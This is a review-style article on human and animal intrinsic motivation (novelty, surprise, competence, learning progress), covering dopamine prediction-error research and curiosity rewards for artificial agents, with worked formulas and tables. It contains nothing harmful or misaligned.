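# Human intrinsic motivation as a model for artificial drives: novelty, competence and social reward

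## What intrinsic motivation is and how reward works

Intrinsic motivation is the tendency to do something for what the activity itself provides, rather than for a separate outcome such as food, money or praise. Adults show it when they do crosswords or climb hills, and infants when they repeatedly drop a spoon from the high chair. Psychologists began to study it seriously in the middle of the twentieth century, mostly in rats and monkeys. Since about 1990, computer scientists have used the idea to build artificial agents that explore without a set task, and some researchers now propose giving machines lasting drives modelled on human ones. How well this works depends partly on what intrinsic motivation is in people and animals, and partly on how the brain makes things rewarding.

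### A motive with no bodily deficit behind it

The leading theory of motivation in the 1940s did not allow for intrinsic motivation. Clark Hull, an American psychologist, traced all behaviour to four bodily needs, which *A History of Human Motivation Theories* (Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci, 2019) lists as food, water, sex and the avoidance of pain. In his theory, a need produces a state of arousal called a drive. Behaviour that brings the body back into balance reduces the drive, and this reduction makes the animal more likely to repeat the behaviour. Animals come to want other things only through their association with these needs. For example, a bell that regularly comes before food becomes attractive, but the attraction fades unless food follows the bell again from time to time. Hull called this secondary reinforcement. *The Nature of Love* (Harlow, 1958) described the prevailing view among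 psychologists that even love was derived from hunger, thirst and pain.

Early findings about rats were hard to reconcile with Hull's theory. In 1930 Henry Nissen found that rats would cross an electrified grid to reach an unfamiliar maze. As Ryan and colleagues point out, crossing the grid should raise arousal, whereas Hull's theory requires something that lowers it. Nagel (2023), in *Knowledge and surprise*, cites a 1925 case in which rats that had gone 24 hours without food returned to cages with fresh bedding and explored the bedding before they touched the food, which lay in the open.

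In a well-known 1950 experiment at the University of Wisconsin, Harry Harlow gave rhesus monkeys a mechanical puzzle with six catches, clasps and levers that came apart only in the right order. Solving it earned no food, and Harlow did not starve the animals first. Sidowski and Lindsley note in *Harry Frederick Harlow* that his monkeys learned complicated tasks without being deprived of food or water. The monkeys worked at the puzzle until they could solve it with high accuracy, and in a passage that Nagel quotes, Harlow reported that their learning curve looked no different from that of hungry or thirsty animals. The phrase "intrinsic motivation" seems to come from this work.

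A follower of Hull could reply that the monkeys had learned earlier in life that handling things leads to food. But according to the encyclopedia article *Stimulation Drives*, infant rhesus monkeys handle objects within days of birth, and by two or three months they learn simple problems when the only reward is something to manipulate. That leaves little time for them to associate handling with food, although a newborn monkey does feed many times in its first days. The monkeys' persistence is stronger evidence against the reply. A secondary reinforcer loses its effect when nothing follows it, yet monkeys in these experiments manipulated devices throughout a ten-hour session, and others held open a spring-loaded door for several hours a day, day after day, to watch a lively scene outside.

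Some psychologists extended Hull's theory by adding drives for manipulation, exploration and activity. Robert White, a psychologist at Harvard, argued in 1959 that these additions ruined the concept of drive. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) sets out his reasons. Exploration repairs no deficit in the tissues. It has no climax comparable to eating or drinking, and tails off gradually. An exploring animal also seeks more novelty, so an increase in the supposed drive can itself be rewarding. White proposed that exploration, manipulation and play all serve competence, by which he meant the ability to deal effectively with one's surroundings. He called the urge behind them effectance, and placed it in "the spare waking time between episodes of homeostatic crisis". He thought Hull was roughly right about hunger and thirst, but that they did not account for all motivation.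 His proposal also departed from psychoanalysis, which then centred on sex and aggression, according to Harvard University's *Robert Winthrop White*.

Daniel Berlyne, at Toronto, started from curiosity. Berlyne (1970), *Curiosidad y Exploracion*, the Spanish version of his 1966 *Science* article, separates two kinds of exploration. In specific exploration, an animal lacks a particular piece of information, finds this uncomfortable, and looks for whatever will supply it. In diversive exploration, the animal wants a suitable amount of novelty, surprise or variety from any source, without lacking any particular information. Berlyne and his colleagues tested the idea of specific exploration by showing people blurred pictures. In preliminary results, a sharp version of the same picture was a better reward for pressing a key than an equally sharp picture of something else.

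Berlyne stayed closer to Hull than White did, because he treated specific curiosity as an unpleasant state that the right event ends. Berlyne and White agreed that hunger, thirst, sex and pain do not explain exploration, but disagreed about what does. *Stimulation Drives* suggests a simpler explanation, that animals may seek changes in stimulation and learn only as a by-product. Mice, rats and monkeys in a dark cage will repeatedly press a lever for a moment of light, which gives them little to learn. The classic experiments cannot rule out this explanation, because they establish a motive without a bodily deficit but do not show exactly what animals seek.

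### What counts as intrinsic

Most psychologists use Richard Ryan and Edward Deci's definition, under which people are intrinsically motivated when they do an activity "for its inherent satisfaction rather than for some separable consequence" (quoted in Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes, 2016, *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning*). They are extrinsically motivated when they do it to attain a separable outcome. To tell which applies, we can ask whether the person would be content to get the outcome without doing the activity.

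A child who reads for stickers has an extrinsic motive if he would happily take the stickers and skip the book. He may also like the story, since one act can have several motives. Stopping the stickers to see whether he keeps reading is an imperfect test, because rewarding a child for an activity can change how much he likes it.

A motive can be intrinsic even when it includes a goal, though such cases are harder to classify. Suppose a chess player badly wants to win, but her opponent fails to turn up and the arbiter awards her the point. If she is delighted, she wanted the rating or the prize, and her motive was extrinsic. If she feels cheated of a game, she wanted to win by playing, which no one can give her separately from the game, and her motive was intrinsic. White's competence motive generally includes a goal in this way, because a person needs something to succeed or fail at.

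The definition does not settle whether a baby who babbles and gets a smile is intrinsically motivated. Read literally, it makes the babbling a means and the motive extrinsic, because a smile can arrive without any babbling. But the activity can also reasonably be seen as the whole exchange of sounds and faces, which includes the smile. For anyone who hopes to copy the motive into a machine, it matters more whether smiles please a baby from the start or only because they have come along with milk. Social reward belongs beside novelty and competence if, like them, it can be rewarding without first being associated with food, whether or not the babbling is classed as intrinsically motivated.

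A long-standing criticism of the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation is that it is circular. If the only evidence that someone enjoys an activity is that they do it unpaid, then saying they do it because they enjoy it explains nothing. Ryan and colleagues report that B. F. Skinner's followers made a similar point, treating intrinsically motivated behaviour as simply behaviour whose external reinforcers nobody had identified yet. Oudeyer and colleagues think Berlyne solved the problem by naming measurable properties of a situation, such as how novel or surprising it is, and using them to predict what an animal will explore. Because those predictions can be wrong, the explanation is not circular.

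### Every reward comes from inside the head

"Intrinsic" can also be taken to mean that a reward arises inside the creature, and "extrinsic" that it comes from the world. This is a separate distinction that divides rewards differently, and it hardly divides them at all.

An animal's nervous system produces the signal that changes its later behaviour, whether the reward is something external, such as sugar, or a solved puzzle. Barto, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, holds that all reward signals are generated inside the organism, including those for a word of praise, water drunk when thirsty or a pleasant memory. The signal also depends on the animal's internal condition. In an experiment he describes, rats learned to run down an alley for food while hungry. When the experimenter then tested some of them well fed, they ran more slowly at once, before they could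 discover that food was now worth less to them.

So the location where a brain computes a reward cannot determine whether the reward is intrinsic. Barto doubts that there is a sharp line between intrinsic and extrinsic rewards. He suggests an evolutionary continuum based on how directly a behavior contributes to survival. Eating contributes directly, while play contributes by a long and uncertain route, and people call a reward intrinsic when the route is long. He does identify a practical difference in the information a brain needs to compute each reward. For food, it needs information about the mouth, the gut and the blood. For novelty or surprise, it needs access to its own memories and expectations, because something is novel only relative to what the animal has met before. An engineer who wants to build a curious machine must likewise connect the reward to what the machine has already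 learned.

### Reward, reward function, value function

Reinforcement learning is the study of how a system can learn by trial and error from a score alone, without being told the right action. The system, or agent, starts in some state, takes an action, and moves to another state. At each step it receives a number, the reward signal, which may be zero. The reward function is the rule that assigns those numbers to states or actions. The agent adjusts its policy, its way of choosing actions in each state, to collect as much reward as possible over time. Designers usually make later reward count for less by multiplying it by a discount factor between 0 and 1, written γ (gamma), for each step of delay.

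A simple reward function for a chess program gives 1 for a win and 0 for everything else. Nearly every move therefore gets a reward of 0, so the reward signal isn't enough to judge whether move twelve was good. But the program can learn a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from each position. For example, a position with a crushing attack has a high value even though its reward is 0.

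An agent's designer, or evolution in an animal's case, provides the reward function, while the agent learns the value function from experience and may get it wrong. Researchers dispute whether a brain contains anything that should be called a reward function. In these terms, Hull's secondary reinforcers have learned value but no reward of their own. He held, in effect, that exploring is one of them, while Harlow, White and Berlyne held that exploring has reward of its own.

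### The prediction error

Learning a value function means correcting a forecast. In a simple example from *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* (Diederen and Fletcher, 2020), someone expects £10 and receives £16, so the error is £6. The learning rate is the fraction of each error that the learner corrects. If it is one half, the next forecast is £13.

That version treats each occasion as a single event. When events unfold in time, good news can arrive before the reward does, and the error has to include changes in what the learner expects from now on:

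δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here δ (delta) is the reward prediction error, r is the reward just received, V(next) is the value of the state the learner has just entered, and V(now) is the value of the state it has just left. "Expects" means only that the learner has a stored estimate. A positive δ raises V(now) and a negative δ lowers it.

Suppose a monkey sits in a quiet room. Occasionally a light comes on without warning, and shortly afterwards the monkey gets a squirt of juice worth 10 units. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9, and let waiting for the light and the time after the juice both have a value of zero.

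| Event | r | γV(next) | V(now) | δ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Juice arrives for the first time | 10 | 0 | 0 | +10 |
| After training, the light comes on | 0 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0 | +9 |
| After training, the juice arrives | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| After training, the juice fails to arrive | 0 | 0 | 10 | −10 |

The first squirt of juice is completely unexpected, so the error is 10. With a learning rate of one half, the value of the light rises to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75, and the error at the juice falls to 5, then 2.5. Once the value reaches 10, the juice is fully predicted and produces no error. The error now occurs at the light, which is the only surprising event left in the sequence. If the juice doesn't come, the error is negative at the moment it was due.

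Under the formula, nothing changes when δ is zero. An animal should therefore learn nothing about a new signal that appears alongside one that already predicts the reward, however often the two occur together. Psychologists had found this effect in the 1960s and named it blocking.

We can also use the formula to work through the old argument about exploration with numbers. Suppose exploring had only a learned value of 10 units, from an earlier association with food. Each time exploring turned up no food, the error would be negative, and the value would fall to 5, then 2.5, and soon almost to zero. The monkeys at the spring-loaded door should then have given up. They didn't, which is a reason to include a reward for the view itself in r.

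### Dopamine neurons and the error signal

In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded individual neurons in the midbrains of macaque monkeys. These cells release dopamine, a chemical that alters how other neurons respond and how their connections change. Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski (1996) applied prediction-error learning to the recordings, and *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) combined the experiments and the theory.

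The results closely match the table. In Diederen and Fletcher's summary, the neurons fired faster for unexpected juice. When a visual signal reliably came first, they fired at the signal and not at the juice. When expected juice failed to come, their firing dropped below its usual rate. Hollerman and Schultz (1998), in *Dopamine neurons report an error in the temporal prediction of reward*, tracked dopamine neurons while monkeys learned a task. The neurons responded strongly to reward early on, when the monkeys made many mistakes, and less as the monkeys mastered the task. They responded again when juice came at an unexpected time, so the prediction evidently included when the reward would come as well as whether it would.

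This finding surprised anyone who thought of dopamine as the brain's pleasure chemical, because a cell that signalled pleasure, or reward as such, should respond to the hundredth squirt of juice about as strongly as to the first.

Recordings show that the signal exists, but not that the animal learns from it. Drug experiments help test whether it does. In one that Diederen and Fletcher review, volunteers played a game for money after taking either L-DOPA, which the body converts into dopamine, or haloperidol, which blocks dopamine's action. The L-DOPA group had larger prediction-error signals in the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain to which many dopamine neurons project. They also chose the better option more often and won more. Another weakness of the early recordings was that the midbrain contains several types of neuron, so the recorded cells might not have been dopaminergic.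 Naoshige Uchida's laboratory later recorded from cells it had identified as dopaminergic by a genetic technique, which *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* (2023) counts as an important advance.

However, *Dopamine error signal to actively cope with lack of expected reward* (2023) found that some dopamine neurons in rats do the reverse, firing more when an expected reward failed to come and less when an unexpected one arrived. The increase in dopamine accompanied the rats' switch to pursuing the next reward. Dopamine neurons also respond to novel events that bring no reward. The formula therefore describes a large and well-studied part of what these cells do, but not every burst of dopamine is a δ.

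The formula also describes only errors, not where r comes from. The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the forebrain, monitors hunger, thirst and temperature, and the brainstem below it runs inborn reactions such as sucking and turning towards a sound, so these are natural places to look for rewards that an animal does not have to learn. The dopamine neurons sit at the top of the brainstem, in the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. They send their signal mainly to the striatum, which helps to select actions, and to the frontal cortex. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, holds much of what a person has learned about objects, places and other people, so a reward for novelty or for someone's approval must draw on it somehow, even if the tendency to seek that reward is innate.

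## Novelty and surprise

A brain or machine that treats new things as rewarding needs a way to measure how new they are. Two common measures are novelty and surprise, which people often confuse. Novelty is how rarely someone has met a thing before, while surprise is how improbable an event was, given what the person expected. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, point out that the two need different machinery. A brain has to check a face against stored memories of faces to recognise it as new. Surprise requires comparing what happens with a prediction, and the brain does not have to search its memories to do this because past experience has already shaped the prediction.

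Novelty and surprise can each occur without the other. In *Novelty is not surprise*, Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021) imagine someone who knows that a room-mate has sent the fridge away for repair. The kitchen without a fridge is a new sight, but not a surprising one. If the repairer brings the fridge back that same evening, a week early, the person is surprised to see it, even though the kitchen looks as it always did.

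Xu and colleagues built an experiment that contains both novelty and surprise. Twelve people moved through a network of ten images by pressing one of four buttons at each, searching for an eleventh image, the goal. Someone pressing buttons at random would need about 10,000 presses to find it. The participants needed 118 on average, although they got no sign along the way that they were getting closer. Wrong presses kept sending them back to a few images, so the images near the goal stayed rare, and a preference for rare images led people towards it. After the fifth success, the experimenters secretly swapped two of the images. No image was new, but familiar ones now appeared in unexpected places. In the model that best fitted people's choices, novelty worked as a reward that drove the search, while surprise made people learn faster after the swap but did not seem to be something they sought.

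### What the formulas reward

A novelty reward can be computed from visit counts alone. One common version is the negative logarithm of the fraction of its steps that the agent has spent in a state. Another is 1 divided by the square root of the number of visits. A surprise reward requires a prediction, because it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to what happened next. Many artificial agents use a cruder measure of surprise, the size of the difference between the predicted and actual observations.

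Suppose an agent has taken 1,000 steps, and has visited one room once and another room 100 times. For surprise, suppose each room has a door that can open onto any of six places. The agent starts as if it had already seen each place once, and counts from there. With natural logarithms, the rewards come out like this:

| Reward | Room visited once | Room visited 100 times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −log(visits ÷ all steps) | 6.9 | 2.3 |
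| 1 ÷ √visits | 1 | 0.1 |
| Surprise, if the door always opens onto the same place | 1.25 | 0.05 |
| Average surprise, if the door opens onto a random place | about 1.8 | about 1.8 |

Surprise fades with experience in a regular environment, as novelty does, but in a random one it persists however many times the agent looks. Prediction error has the same defect. The best guess for the roll of a fair die is 3.5, and the squared error of that guess still averages 2.9 after a million rolls.

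The two novelty formulas also differ in how a room's reward changes over time. With the square root it can only fall, but with the logarithm it slowly rises while the agent stays away. For example, five visits in five steps give a novelty of zero, and five visits in 500 steps give 4.6.

### A bonus for new things

Kakade and Dayan (2002), in *Dopamine*, tried to explain why dopamine neurons respond to new stimuli that predict no reward. A conspicuous new stimulus excites these neurons for a few to a great many trials, and then the response fades. Kakade and Dayan reproduce a recording from a cat in which a dopamine neuron fired in response to a new tone, and then its firing rate briefly fell below the resting rate.

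Their simplest proposal adds a term n, the novelty bonus, to the prediction error:

δ = r + n + γV(next) − V(now)

If the bonus n shrinks as 1 divided by the number of presentations, a new tone that brings no juice produces an error of 1 the first time, 0.5 the second time and 0.04 the twenty-fifth. Nothing warns the animal that the tone is coming, so learning cannot cancel the response, which lasts until the tone is familiar. Learning can produce the dip. If the bonus lasts for two moments instead of one, the animal comes to expect it at the second moment but gets a little less than it expected, because the bonus is shrinking.

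The novelty bonus n enters the formula in the same place as juice, so its effects spread in the same way. Places that lead to new things acquire value, and the animal will plan a route to them. This is useful in moderation because an animal usually has to visit an unfamiliar place more than once to learn what each action does there. But a bonus that fades too slowly will keep the animal away from food it already knows about.

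Kakade and Dayan also considered the shaping bonus, a device from computer science that avoids this drawback. The agent gains a fixed amount on entering a new state and loses the same amount on leaving it. The bonus draws the agent in, but the gain and loss cancel over a whole visit, so it cannot change which course of action is best in the long run. It also produces a burst and then a dip on the first presentation, before any learning. The cat recording did not show clearly how the dip developed over the early trials, so it could not distinguish between the two proposals.

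The same burst of firing could be a novelty bonus, which would make a new tone valuable to the animal in itself, as juice is, or a shaping bonus, which would only draw the animal toward the tone.

### Four pence for an unfamiliar postcard

Brain imaging in people gave some support to the idea that the brain treats novelty as a reward. Wittmann, Bunzeck and colleagues (2007), in *Anticipation of novelty recruits reward system and hippocampus while promoting recollection*, showed 15 people coloured squares that predicted, with 75% accuracy, whether the next picture would be new or familiar. The region of the midbrain that contains the dopamine neurons was more active after a square that predicted a new picture. It was also more active when a new picture came unexpectedly than when a square had predicted it, and dopamine neurons respond to rewards such as juice in the same two ways.

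The following year Wittmann, Daw and colleagues (2008), in *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans*, tested whether people act on such a bonus. Participants repeatedly chose among four landscape postcards, each with its own fixed chance of paying £1. The experimenters occasionally replaced one postcard with another. They had shown participants half the postcards beforehand, without revealing how likely any of them was to pay. A postcard participants had never seen was therefore no more uncertain than one they had seen, and on average no more valuable, so a purely rational chooser would have ignored whether a postcard was familiar.

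The 15 people in the analysis behaved as if a new postcard were worth 41 pence before they had tried it and a familiar one 37, a premium of about 4 pence. Activity in the ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum, followed both the ordinary prediction error and the extra error that the premium would cause. It followed the premium more strongly in people whose premium was larger. The premium varied a lot between people and was negative for at least one. Wittmann and colleagues concluded that people use novelty as an easy substitute for uncertainty. Novelty and uncertainty usually go together in everyday life, but relying on novelty leaves shoppers open to being sold "old wine in a new skin". They also noted that imaging cannot show that the striatal activity caused the choices.

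This result is weaker evidence for novelty as a reward than it seems. In the model, the premium is an inflated first guess about how much money a postcard will pay, and experience then corrects it. Kakade and Dayan had pointed out that a fixed shaping bonus is mathematically equivalent to such a guess. So the participants may have enjoyed new postcards, or they may only have overestimated how much the postcards would pay. These explanations are hard to separate in a task where every picture might pay.

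Koster, Seow and colleagues (2016), in *Stimulus Novelty Energizes Actions in the Absence of Explicit Reward*, tested the effect of novelty without giving people a choice between options. Sixty people pressed a button to show where a circle had appeared, after a picture of something such as a boat or a car indicated whether they should respond. They took 575 milliseconds on average after a new picture and 589 after a familiar one, although a new picture ought to take longer to classify. Novelty evidently speeds people up even when it has nothing to do with what they can win. This doesn't show that they find novelty rewarding, because a loud noise can also speed people up and few would work to hear one.

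### Dopamine as a measure of ignorance

A more recent model, presented in *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* (Wang, Lak and colleagues, 2024), gives the dopamine response a different role. The paper reanalysed recordings from 58 dopamine neurons in monkeys that were learning which new pictures predicted juice. Between 0.1 and 0.2 seconds after a picture appeared, the firing depended on how often the monkey had seen it and not on how likely juice was. Between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, once the monkey had learned the pictures, the firing depended on the chance of juice. The same neurons could therefore carry both signals separately, at different times.

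The early dopamine signal is useful for estimating the uncertainty about an option's average payout. If the payouts have a spread of S, that uncertainty after n tries is S divided by the square root of n. With a spread of 10 points, it falls from 10 points after one try to 1 point after a hundred. In the model, the striatum learns each option's average payout and spread, and the early burst of dopamine, which shrinks as the option becomes familiar, multiplies the spread. The product is close to the uncertainty that a statistician would use to decide which options are worth another try.

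The neurons did not match this ideal exactly. Their response faded faster, roughly as n to the power −0.79 rather than −0.5, where n is the number of viewings. By the hundredth viewing, the fading part had fallen to under 3% of its first value instead of 10%. The response also settled above zero. In simulated gambling tasks, the difference in fading speed hardly affected performance.

In this model, novelty acts at the moment of choice, and only by magnifying uncertainty. It is not a reward and adds nothing to what the animal learns about an option's value, so being new doesn't make an option more attractive if it has given exactly the same reward every time. Wang and colleagues therefore predict that a pulse of extra dopamine in the first 0.2 seconds after the options appear would make an animal explore more on that very choice, before it can learn anything. The recordings they used cannot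 test this, because nobody manipulated the neurons.

### New smells in the tail of the striatum

In *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling*, Menegas, Babayan and colleagues (2017) found that dopamine signals in mice differ between parts of the striatum, whereas all the accounts above treat dopamine as a single broadcast. They measured activity in dopamine fibres in the ventral striatum and in the tail of the striatum, at the back, while mice smelled odours for the first time. In the tail, the fibres responded strongly to a new odour, and the response shrank over the first 30 presentations. In the ventral striatum, the fibres did not respond to new odours, even on the first trial. They began responding only after about two weeks of training, and only to odours that predicted water.

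The tail fibres also responded to unpleasant puffs of air and to a tone about as loud as the background noise, and their activity did not dip when expected water failed to arrive, so they were not signalling value in any ordinary sense. Their response faded more slowly for an odour that led to water or an air puff than for one that led to nothing, so it did not depend only on the number of encounters. Menegas and colleagues argue that this signal directs attention to whatever may be worth learning about, good or bad, and that the prediction error in the ventral striatum contains no novelty bonus. *Salience memories formed by value, novelty and aversiveness jointly shape object responses in the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia* similarly reports that how much an object stood out fitted the responses better than how good or bad it was.

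If the mouse result holds generally, the novelty bonus theory is wrong about the ventral striatum, where its supporters looked for the bonus. The result conflicts with the human imaging, which found the bonus there, and is hard to reconcile with the monkey recordings, since those neurons probably send their fibres there. The monkeys and people may have come to expect something good from new pictures, because new pictures could bring rewards in their tasks. But Menegas and colleagues also gave some mice a week of daily practice in which new odours sometimes meant water, and the ventral striatum still did not respond to the next new odour. Differences between species, or between smells and pictures, may matter more. Other experiments have found that dopamine rises in the ventral striatum when rodents enter a new place, so the mouse result may apply to new objects but not to new surroundings.

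### Wanting to see something new

None of this explains why an animal would go out of its way for novelty. Ogasawara, Sogukpinar and colleagues (2022), in *A primate temporal cortex–zona incerta pathway for novelty seeking*, gave four monkeys a chance to seek it. On some trials, a familiar pattern turned into a never-seen one as soon as the monkey looked at it. On others, it turned into another familiar pattern. Juice came at the same time and in the same amount wherever the monkey looked. All four monkeys looked sooner at the patterns that led to something new. In a separate test, three monkeys given a choice between the two kinds of pattern preferred the ones that led to novelty.

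While the monkeys did this, many neurons in the zona incerta, a thin region beneath the thalamus, became active just before the eyes moved towards a pattern that would turn into something new. Most of the recorded dopamine neurons did not distinguish these patterns from the others, although they responded to unexpected juice as usual. Mild electrical stimulation of the zona incerta made the eye movements easier to trigger, and inactivating it reduced novelty seeking, so the region helps to cause the behaviour. The predictions of novelty seem to come from part of the temporal cortex that deals with vision and memory for objects. In mice, Ahmadlou, Houba and colleagues (2021) found that neurons in the middle part of the zona incerta are essential for the decision to investigate an object or another mouse.

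These monkeys are the best evidence that novelty is rewarding in itself. They learned which familiar patterns led to new ones without being rewarded with juice, so something about seeing a new pattern must have driven the learning. But the dopamine prediction error, the usual explanation for such learning, mostly did not reflect novelty, at least once the monkeys had learned the task. The human midbrain response to coloured squares seems to contradict this, but imaging cannot isolate dopamine neurons from their neighbours. The monkeys' brains therefore seem to process the desire for novelty largely separately from the desire for juice. This is a reason to keep an artificial agent's novelty reward separate instead of adding it to the main reward.

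### The noisy television

In 2017, Deepak Pathak and colleagues at Berkeley trained agents that earned reward for failing to predict the consequences of their own actions. A new corridor rewards such an agent until it learns to predict what it will see there, and then it moves on to the next. The weakness of this method is that anything random stays unpredictable and so keeps producing reward. To avoid this, Pathak's group had the agents predict a compressed version of the image that kept only what helped to work out which action the agent had just taken. Leaves moving in the wind carry no information about that action, so the compressed version left them out.

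A year later, Yuri Burda and colleagues, including Pathak, put a television in a virtual maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Because the picture now depended on what the agent did, filtering out things outside its control was no longer a reliable defence. With the television on, agents that were curious in this sense took much longer to learn to reach the goal. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

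Randomness also attracts agents driven by signals other than prediction error. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) note that artificial agents seeking either surprise or novelty stay attracted to randomness, while agents seeking information gain, the change in their own beliefs, lose interest once there is nothing left to learn. The logarithmic formula shows why this happens with novelty. An agent that divides its time evenly among 50 random states visits each on one step in 50, so each keeps a novelty of 3.9, compared with 1.8 if there are only six states. A larger random region therefore gives a larger novelty reward, and under this formula the reward does not fade however long the agent stays.

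Many researchers assumed that people do not have this problem, since nobody watches static for long. Modirshanechi and colleagues tested the assumption.

### Fifty random rooms

Their participants moved through a network of 61 states, each shown as an image with three buttons below it. Six states formed a path to the goals. Two were traps that sent people back towards the start. Another 50 made up a random region, which people could enter from the fourth state on the path. Inside it, two of the three buttons led to another random image and the third always led back to the path. The remaining three states were goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. Participants knew that the three goals existed and that they had to reach a goal in each of five rounds. They did not know that the path practically always led to the same goal, or that the chance of reaching either of the others was about one in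 a hundred million.

Chance determined how much that goal paid, which gave people three different levels of hope for a larger reward. Of the 57 people in the analysis, 21 kept finding the 2-franc goal and could reasonably hope for better, 19 found the 3-franc goal, and 17 found the 4-franc goal and had nothing better to look for.

In the first round, people searched without knowing where the goals were. They learned to avoid the traps, and they spent more time in the random region in the second half of the round than in the first. From the second round on, they could return directly to the goal they had found or keep looking. Those who had found only 2 francs took the longest and spent the largest share of their steps in the random region, while the 4-franc group spent the smallest. The 2-franc group's searches were about as long in the fifth round as in the second. Even in the 4-franc group,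 some people kept entering the random region.

A test afterwards showed that the participants had not been lost. The experimenters gave each person a sheet with some of the images and asked them to draw the connections. At least 75% of participants drew each link along the path correctly, and 30 of the 57 drew the whole path. The sheet also included one of the 50 random images, and 28% connected it to the right place on the path, though half of them had never made that move. Nobody connected an image from outside the experiment to that place.

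Modirshanechi and colleagues then fitted four learning models to the choices. The models differed only in their intrinsic reward, which was novelty, surprise, information gain or none. In all three groups, the novelty model best described most participants, and the information-gain model came second. Given what a person had done so far, the novelty model predicted the next button correctly more than 40% of the time in the first round and more than 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing.

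The comparison between groups calls for some caution. The researchers dropped four people as inattentive because they took more than three times their group's average number of actions after the first round. Three of the four were in the 4-franc group. These three may instead have been the keenest explorers, in which case leaving them out makes the people with nothing to gain look less exploratory than they were.

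The 2-franc group's behaviour can also be explained as a search for more money. They knew that better goals existed, and the random region was by far the largest place to look. Modirshanechi and colleagues agree that it made sense for this group to keep searching, but they think too much of the search went into the random region, round after round, when a learner that kept track of what it had found would have given up on it. The hope of more money can't explain why some people in the 4-franc group also wandered there, but there were not many of them.

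### A good description and a poor design

The paper interprets the results as evidence that people explore by seeking novelty, and that they explore more when they are more optimistic about finding something better. It compares the 4-franc wanderers to people who keep scrolling through short videos when they know of better things to do. On this view, the old assumption about static was correct but irrelevant, because a screen of grey noise soon looks the same from one moment to the next, while a new channel at each press does not. The model has 27 adjustable parameters, and the paper presents it as a summary of thousands of choices, not as a confirmed account of what goes on in people's heads. The paper also does not claim that the model covers other kinds of exploration, such as simply looking around.

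Novelty reward is the best description so far of what people did in this task, but that is no reason to build it into a machine. In a network without the random region, all three intrinsic rewards would have steered an agent away from the traps and towards the goal, so a designer who tested only there would see nothing wrong with novelty. With the random region added, an agent rewarded for novelty keeps returning to that region, where it gains nothing.

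People can live with this flaw because most of what is new to them really is unknown, and because they get hungry, get tired and have other obligations. An artificial agent has none of these limits unless someone builds them in, and one that browses the web will never run out of pages it has not seen. A designer who wants human curiosity without endless scrolling would do better to reward information gain or learning progress, even though people seem to follow something cruder. Those rewards run out when there is nothing more to learn.

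## Learning progress and infant curiosity

An alternative to novelty seeking is the theory that people, especially infants, prefer whatever they are currently getting better at. A baby would then lose interest in a rattle once she knew what it did, and would never be interested in a crossword because she could not make any progress on it. The theory has two mathematical versions. One rewards information gain, the change in the learner's beliefs, and the other rewards learning progress, the rate at which the learner's predictions or skills improve. It is hard to tell whether children follow either version, since much of the evidence comes from where babies look.

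### How much an event teaches

Suppose a shape vanishes from the middle of a screen and reappears in one of the four corners. A learner with no idea which corner to expect gives each a probability of 25%. After the shape reappears at the top left, the learner gives that corner 40% and the others 20% each. The learner can get these estimates by counting appearances as if the shape had already appeared once in each corner.

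The surprise of this event depends only on the old 25%. With logarithms to base 2 it is −log₂(0.25), or 2 bits, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads. Information gain compares the new beliefs with the old ones:

gain = the sum, over all four corners, of new × log₂(new ÷ old)

The top left corner contributes 0.4 × log₂(0.40 ÷ 0.25), which is 0.271. The other three together contribute 3 × 0.2 × log₂(0.20 ÷ 0.25), which is −0.193. The total is 0.078 bits, far less than the surprise. Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The same counting rule gives the values for later events:

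| Event | Surprise (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First appearance, in any corner | 2.0 | 0.078 |
| Top left for the second time running | 1.3 | 0.029 |
| Top left for the tenth time running | 0.4 | 0.001 |
| A different corner, after nine times at the top left | 3.7 | 0.036 |
| Any corner, after 25 appearances in each | 2.0 | 0.0002 |

An appearance in a different corner after nine at the top left is the most surprising event in the table, but the learner gains less than half as much information from it as from the first appearance. The last row shows why a learner that seeks information gain stops watching a noisy television.

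To calculate information gain, though, the learner needs a probability for every possible outcome. This is feasible with four corners, but not for a baby in a kitchen, where too many things could happen.

### Mastered, learnable and random

Learning progress requires only a record of past mistakes:

learning progress = average error a while ago − average error now

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber built an early version in 1991. His program moved around a grid, and each time it encountered a situation, its reward was how much its prediction error for that situation fell from just before the encounter to just after. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, object that a single before-and-after comparison is too easily affected by chance. Their robot averages its error over roughly the last 25 predictions and compares that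 with the same average 15 predictions earlier.

Take three activities, in each of which the learner has to guess which of four things will happen:

| Activity | Wrong guesses earlier | Wrong guesses now | Learning progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mastered | 2% | 2% | 0 |
| Learnable | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Random | 75% | 75% | 0 |

An agent that seeks surprise chooses the random activity and stays there, because its prediction error is highest there. Oudeyer and colleagues give the example of a robot that keeps running into a wall because it cannot predict how it will bounce. An agent that seeks learning progress chooses the learnable activity until its prediction error levels off. The reward then disappears, and the agent looks for something else.

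The formula works only if the learner compares errors from the same kind of activity. If a robot switched from the random activity to the mastered one, its overall error would fall from 75% to 2%, and it would receive a large reward without having learned anything. So Oudeyer's robot sorts its experiences into kinds and keeps a separate list of errors for each.

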